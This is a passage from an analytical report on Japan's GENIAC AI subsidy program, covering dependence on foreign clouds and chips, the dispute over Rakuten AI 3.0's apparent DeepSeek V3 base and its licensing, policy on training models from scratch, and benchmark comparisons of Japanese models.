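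There is a case for GENIAC's neutrality between Japanese and foreign clouds, since its purpose is to produce models and a startup that had to use a Japanese cloud might get fewer chips for its money or less help when training went wrong. But METI is also spending about 115 billion yen partly to make Japan less dependent on American clouds, while its AI grants help pay Japanese companies' AWS bills. The ministry had little alternative in early 2024. By the start of Cycle 3 in August 2025, far more domestic capacity was available, and METI could reasonably have given applicants a few extra points for using it.

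### Sakana AI, Noetra and the remaining dependence

The clearest sign of change is that Sakana AI chose a Japanese GPU cloud, Sakura Internet's Koukaryoku PHY, for its Cycle 4 GENIAC project. Sakura announced the choice, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project*. The project is to develop AI agents suited to Japanese institutions, customs and language. In Cycle 1, Sakana AI had to use the American cloud that METI picked. Sakana AI is one of Japan's best-known AI companies, so its choice suggests that Sakura, which received the largest of METI's six subsidies, can compete for demanding customers.

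It is only one of METI's 16 projects in Cycle 4, and suppliers have an incentive to announce their famous customers. KDDI, another grantee, may use its own subsidized GPU facilities, but the published list does not show whether it does. AWS could easily be supplying most of the rest. Until NEDO or the suppliers release more figures, nobody can tell whether Cycle 4 marks a shift toward Japanese clouds.

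Sakana AI's choice of Sakura's service still leaves it reliant on foreign chips, because the service runs on Nvidia GPUs. So do all four recent expansions that METI listed in November 2025, including SoftBank's system of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Noetra, which has a far larger public award, will rely on foreign chips on a much bigger scale. *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs. That is about 30 times the number of chips that Cycle 1's budget could keep running, and each chip is much faster. If Noetra or its Japanese partners own the machines, a foreign cloud company could not cut off their access or be ordered to hand over their data. But Noetra will depend on Nvidia to deliver the chips and later replace them, and a good part of the public money will presumably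 leave Japan to pay for them.

Sumikawa notes that some policymakers doubt the whole idea of sovereign AI because it relies on foreign hardware, and warns that this reliance could give outsiders access to data or control over infrastructure. The worry about supply is better founded than the worry about data, which seems overstated because a company that sells a chip gets much less access than one that runs the server.

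Japan has at least one potential alternative in Preferred Networks, a GENIAC grantee that also designs AI chips. METI is funding its work on a more energy-efficient chip, which as of 2024 was expected in 2026, and plans to let developers test chips from several makers. Yet Preferred Networks is on AWS's list for Cycle 3. Its own chips may not have been ready for training large models, or renting may have made sense while the government paid up to two-thirds of the bill. The state's much larger investment in Rapidus addresses manufacturing. Even if Rapidus succeeds, Japanese developers will still need a domestic chip design and accompanying software that they would choose over Nvidia's.

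## Foreign base models and the performance of funded models

A grantee can depend on foreign companies for its base model as well as its servers and chips. Most of the debate about this concerns Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese language model that Rakuten released in March 2026. It appears to be a further-trained version of DeepSeek's V3.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten won its grant with a plan for a rather different model. In July 2025, Rakuten (2025) announced its selection for Cycle 3 and said it would develop an open-weight model with a much larger memory, which could draw on a user's past conversations. According to NEDO's summary of the project, Rakuten planned to build the model around a technique called Factorization Memory and train it on 4 to 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of selected open text. The summary mentions no base model and presents the project as a remedy for the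 weaknesses of models that use attention, the standard mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others.

On December 18, Rakuten (2025) introduced Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. It had about 700 billion parameters, and GENIAC paid part of the training cost. Rakuten credited "the best models from the open source community" without naming any. Watanabe of METI welcomed the model in the same announcement.

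Rakuten did not mention Factorization Memory this time, but it described the model's structure. The model was a mixture of experts, meaning that it was divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. Three of its layers were ordinary, and in the rest each token passed through eight specialized experts and one shared expert. DeepSeek's V3 has the same arrangement, so a specialist could have guessed the base model three months before the release.

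Rakuten (2026) published the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0 on March 17 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The same day, Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that developers had found "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, which tells other software how to load the model. King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site, reported in *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) that the number of layers (61) and their width (7,168) also matched DeepSeek-V3. On the model's page, Rakuten (2026) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Both figures are the same as V3's.

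All this shows only that the two models share an architecture. Rakuten may have had enough computing power to copy V3's architecture and train its own weights. About 850 chips running continuously from August to mid-December would have matched the GPU-hours of V3's training, and Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025) reports that Rakuten has "thousands" of Nvidia chips. But Rakuten's credit to open-source models and its later handling of the license suggest that it reused V3's weights. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone with enough storage could settle the question by comparing them.

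The first upload left out DeepSeek's license, according to King of Computer Media, and critics called this "license laundering". Rakuten then added a file named NOTICE that acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright. The site says V3 came under the MIT license, which requires little more than such a notice, but that license covered only V3's code, according to a post in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*. The weights came under a license that DeepSeek (2023) wrote itself. It bans certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a modified model to pass on the bans, which Apache 2.0 does not include. DeepSeek switched to MIT for the weights of an updated V3 in March 2025. The NOTICE file fixes most of the problem if Rakuten started from the update, but releasing the model under Apache 2.0 alone may still break the terms if it started from the original.

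### Using, hiding and subsidizing a foreign base

Critics objected that Rakuten had used a Chinese base model, had not said so, and had spent public money on the work. These complaints often appear together, but some are much stronger than others.

The objection to using a Chinese base model is the weakest. King of Computer Media notes that the Japanese government had warned its ministries about DeepSeek and that companies such as Toyota had banned employees from using it. The main worry was that DeepSeek's own service stores personal data in China, but running downloaded weights sends no data to DeepSeek, and Rakuten says it runs the model in its own isolated cloud.

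Political slant is a more serious concern. 磯野 and 熊谷 (Isono and Kumagai, 2026), in *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み*, write that Chinese models have built-in censorship and state ideology. Further training may not remove these. Rakuten could have addressed the concern by publishing its model's answers to questions on topics such as Taiwan or the Second World War. Isono and Kumagai, who work at a government-backed Japanese institute that studies developing economies, still argue that Japan should not ban Chinese AI.

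They criticize the lack of disclosure much more harshly, and say that companies' loose use of the phrase "domestic AI" damaged trust in the whole industry. Rakuten's English announcements do not call the model domestic, but the phrase "Japan's largest" invites that reading. An AI researcher who posts as umiyuki asked why Rakuten had plainly credited the French model Mistral 7B as the base of its first language model but was vague about the base of this one. It is hard to see a good reason for the change. Naming V3 would have taken some prestige from Rakuten, but users need that information when they choose a model.

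Rakuten has a decent defense of its use of public money, since GENIAC allows continued pre-training of foreign models, and objections to that rule belong with METI. But the defense depends on how much training Rakuten did, because the current rules exclude projects that only fine-tune a foreign model. In December, Rakuten described tuning the model for conversation as a "further" step, which suggests that it had done other training first, but it did not say how much. King of Computer Media calls the result a "rebrand", which would be close to the truth if Rakuten trained V3 on a few billion tokens, but plainly unfair if it used all 4 to 5 trillion tokens in its plan, about 30% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used.

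The change of plan also needs explaining. The released model still uses DeepSeek's form of attention, according to rakuten-junliu, in *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a page for a compressed copy of the model. Rakuten's Hugging Face page lists a member with a matching name, so the account's owner probably works there. Rakuten may have developed Factorization Memory in a separate model, or NEDO may have approved a new plan. If neither happened, the public paid for a different project from the one NEDO's reviewers chose.

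Rakuten had not responded publicly when King of Computer Media published its account, and neither METI nor NEDO appears to have replied to the criticism.

### How many grantees adapt existing models

Further training is common in GENIAC. In at least 11 of the 24 Cycle 3 summaries, grantees planned to start from an existing model.

| Starting point in the plan | Grantees |
|---|---|
| Grantee's own earlier model | Preferred Networks, Sansan, SyntheticGestalt |
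| Another developer's Japanese model | Precision |
| Named foreign model | AIdeaLab |
| Existing model, not named | ABEJA, Airion, Degas, Karakuri, Nishika, Nomura Research Institute |

ABEJA, for example, planned to further train a language model with no more than tens of billions of parameters to make it better at handling long documents, planning and using software tools. Airion planned to continue pre-training an existing model and then fine-tune it to write the programs that control factory machines. Nomura Research Institute aimed to avoid depending on any particular base model, so that it could switch when a better open model appeared. That is a sensible aim for a company that sells financial tools and has no particular interest in owning the base model.

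AIdeaLab came closest to the limit of what GENIAC allows. It planned to fine-tune several copies of Wan 2.1, a video model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and apparently to combine them into a mixture of experts. Combining them presumably makes the project more than fine-tuning.

It is unclear from NEDO's summaries what the other 13 projects started from, so neither group can be fully counted. None of the 13 developers explicitly said it would train from scratch, although Kotoba may have meant this when it planned to pre-train a speech model of 8 billion parameters on up to 2 million hours of audio. The starting points are clearer for Cycle 1. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), Preferred Elements, Stockmark and Professor Matsuo's laboratory all trained language models from scratch, while ABEJA continued training Mixtral, another model from Mistral.

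METI also uses a loose definition of "domestic" in its prize contest. One track requires entrants to use a domestic foundation model, and in July 2026 METI and NEDO added Shisa.AI, a Tokyo company, to the list of eligible developers. One of Shisa.AI's largest models builds on Llama, which the American company Meta developed.

### Training from scratch as a policy

The case for further training is mainly about cost. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. NII's director reports in 黒橋 (Kurohashi, 2026), *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, that the pre-training recipe for LLM-jp-4, a family of models that NII trains from scratch, uses 11.74 trillion tokens. For the version with 8 billion parameters, this comes to:

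6 × 8 billion × 11.74 trillion ≈ 5.6 × 10²³ calculations

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so the training would take roughly 390,000 GPU-hours. The average Cycle 1 grant would have bought almost exactly that much. By the same arithmetic, continuing to train a model four times as large on 100 billion tokens takes about 13,000 GPU-hours, a thirtieth as much.

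Adapting an existing foreign model is cheaper than training one from scratch, and often gives a better model too. Kurohashi reports that the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 has about the same average score as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. That is a respectable result, but both foreign models were free to download by August 2025, eight months before NII released LLM-jp-4. A startup that wants a useful product from a six-month grant would usually be unwise to train from scratch.

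Kurohashi argues that training models from scratch is still worthwhile because it produces knowledge and skilled people. NII publishes its training data and recipes so that researchers can study how a model acquires its abilities. A developer who starts from V3 cannot do this, or check whether the base model learned from copyrighted text or benchmark questions. NII's language model center had 149 members in July 2026. More than half were students, and Kurohashi says that most of the participating students go on to research and development jobs in companies. This is better evidence of training people than METI has offered for GENIAC, though NII now does this work under a separate education ministry program.

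Pre-training skill also protects Japan against losing access to new foreign models. Japanese companies can keep using the V3 weights they have downloaded, but DeepSeek and Alibaba could stop releasing new ones. Without experienced pre-training teams, Japan would then have to learn quickly or keep adapting aging models. This risk justifies supporting a few such teams, but not making every developer of surgical or construction software pre-train its own models. The Cycle 4 rules partly reflect this by reserving the longer grants for projects that train from scratch.

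After adapting foreign models, Sakana AI now plans, of its own accord, to pre-train a model called Sawara. Its GENIAC Cycle 4 project aims to develop agents, so it is unclear whether GENIAC will pay for any of Sawara.

South Korea is much stricter. Its program for sovereign foundation models, which began with five teams, excludes fine-tuned versions of foreign models. In January 2026, the government dropped Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest search company, because its model used encoder weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The encoder turns images and other inputs into numbers that the language model can process. If Rakuten AI 3.0 does derive from V3, it would violate the South Korean rules much more clearly than Naver Cloud's model did.

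The Korean rule gives the word "sovereign" a clear meaning and stops teams in the program from quietly renaming a Chinese model. But the program lost one of the country's most experienced developers over one component. The rule suits a program meant to produce a national base model. In GENIAC, it would rule out Nomura's and AIdeaLab's projects, which are reasonable uses of a subsidy meant to get AI into industry. A disclosure rule would suit GENIAC better. NEDO could require every grantee to name its base model and state how many tokens of training it added. This would address the strongest complaint about Rakuten and add almost no burden.

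### Benchmark results

In December, Rakuten's main evidence of its model's quality was its score on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning and mathematics. Another AI model grades the answers out of 10.

| Model | Base | Score | Developer is a GENIAC grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | apparently DeepSeek V3 | 8.88 | Yes |
| gpt-4o | OpenAI's own | 8.67 | – |
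| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b | Qwen 2.5 | 8.04 | Yes |
| qwen2.5-bakeneko-32b | Qwen 2.5 | 8.01 | – |
| plamo-2.1-prime (Preferred Networks) | own | 7.85 | Yes |
| shisa-v2-llama3.1-405b | Llama 3.1 | 7.54 | – |
| Stockmark-2-100B | own | 7.48 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B | Llama 3.3 | 6.51 | – |

Rakuten's model has only a small lead over GPT-4o, which was an old model by then. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 four months before Rakuten's announcement. A version of GPT-4o also graded the answers. Rakuten followed a public leaderboard in using it as the grader and ran the test with software from the Institute of Science Tokyo, so the comparison is at least reproducible. It shows that Rakuten had a good Japanese chat model by the standards of 2024.

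The other scores are more useful for comparing adapted foreign models with models trained from scratch. ABEJA's adapted Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, scored higher than Stockmark's from-scratch model, which is three times as large. Yet Preferred Networks' from-scratch model scored higher than both adapted versions of Llama, one of which has 405 billion parameters. A foreign base clearly does not guarantee a high score, and the choice of base seems to matter a great deal. Each model has only one score on one benchmark, so the small differences mean little.

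When Rakuten released the weights in March, it added tests of Japanese culture and history, graduate-level reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The next morning it updated some scores for two rival models, ABEJA's QwQ32b-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B. King of Computer Media complained that both are far smaller than Rakuten's model. The complaint is partly fair, but Rakuten's model is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion parameters at a time, so its total size matters less.

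The December comparison also left out DeepSeek's V3, which is a more important omission. Rakuten had promised in its plan to compare its model with the best existing open-source model. Testing V3 before and after Rakuten's training would show what the training, and the subsidy for it, had added. Rakuten AI 3.0 scored about two points more than Rakuten AI 2.0, but it has 14 times as many parameters and apparently a much stronger base. V3 might have done nearly as well without Rakuten's training.

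rakuten-junliu reports that Rakuten AI 3.0 scored 85.3% on MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and 94.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. DeepSeek reported 87.1% and 89.3% for V3 before its conversational tuning. The test settings differ, so the comparison is rough, and the safest reading is that Rakuten did not greatly damage the model's general ability. Neither test measures performance in Japanese, where any gain should appear.

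The same problem affects Rakuten's claim of up to 90% savings compared with other companies' frontier models. V3 is cheap to run because so few of its parameters are active at once, and Rakuten would presumably get most of the saving by running V3 as DeepSeek released it. Rakuten still buys foreign AI too. ケータイ Watch's *楽天モバイル、法人向け「Rakuten AI for Business」にClaude活用の分析機能などを追加* (2026) reports that in August 2026 its mobile subsidiary added research and data-analysis features that run on Anthropic's Claude to its AI service for businesses. Rakuten evidently did not consider Rakuten AI 3.0 the best choice for everything, though this doesn't prove the model is bad, since plenty of companies use several.

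NII's newer results give some support to the idea that Japanese developers can outperform foreign ones on Japanese material. On a multiple-choice test of Japanese culture that NII wrote itself, with questions such as how to behave in a hot spring, the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 scored 47%, against 34% for gpt-oss-20b and 21% for Qwen3-8B. The sample question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. Qwen3-8B scored below that, and an older NII model scored 0.5%, a result that ignorance alone is unlikely to explain. Some models probably failed to give their answers in the required form, so the gap in cultural knowledge may be smaller than the gap in scores.

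GENIAC did not fund LLM-jp-4, but Precision's Cycle 3 project builds on SIP-jmed-LLM, a medical version of NII's earlier models. Kurohashi says SIP-jmed-LLM was the first sovereign model trained from scratch to reach the passing standard of Japan's medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached that standard in 2023. The case for Precision's model therefore depends on what it can do with Japanese medical records under a hospital's control. In line with this, the company aims to halve the time doctors spend writing and to have 20,000 doctors using its product by fiscal 2030.

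Workplace trials are a better way to judge such models than exam scores. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's shared computer systems, is testing domestic models alongside Claude and Amazon's Nova. The trial includes models from Preferred Networks and Fujitsu, both GENIAC grantees, though GENIAC may not have funded those particular models. If civil servants who can choose freely keep using a Japanese model for ordinary drafting and searching, that will be stronger evidence of its quality than an exam score slightly above GPT-4o's.
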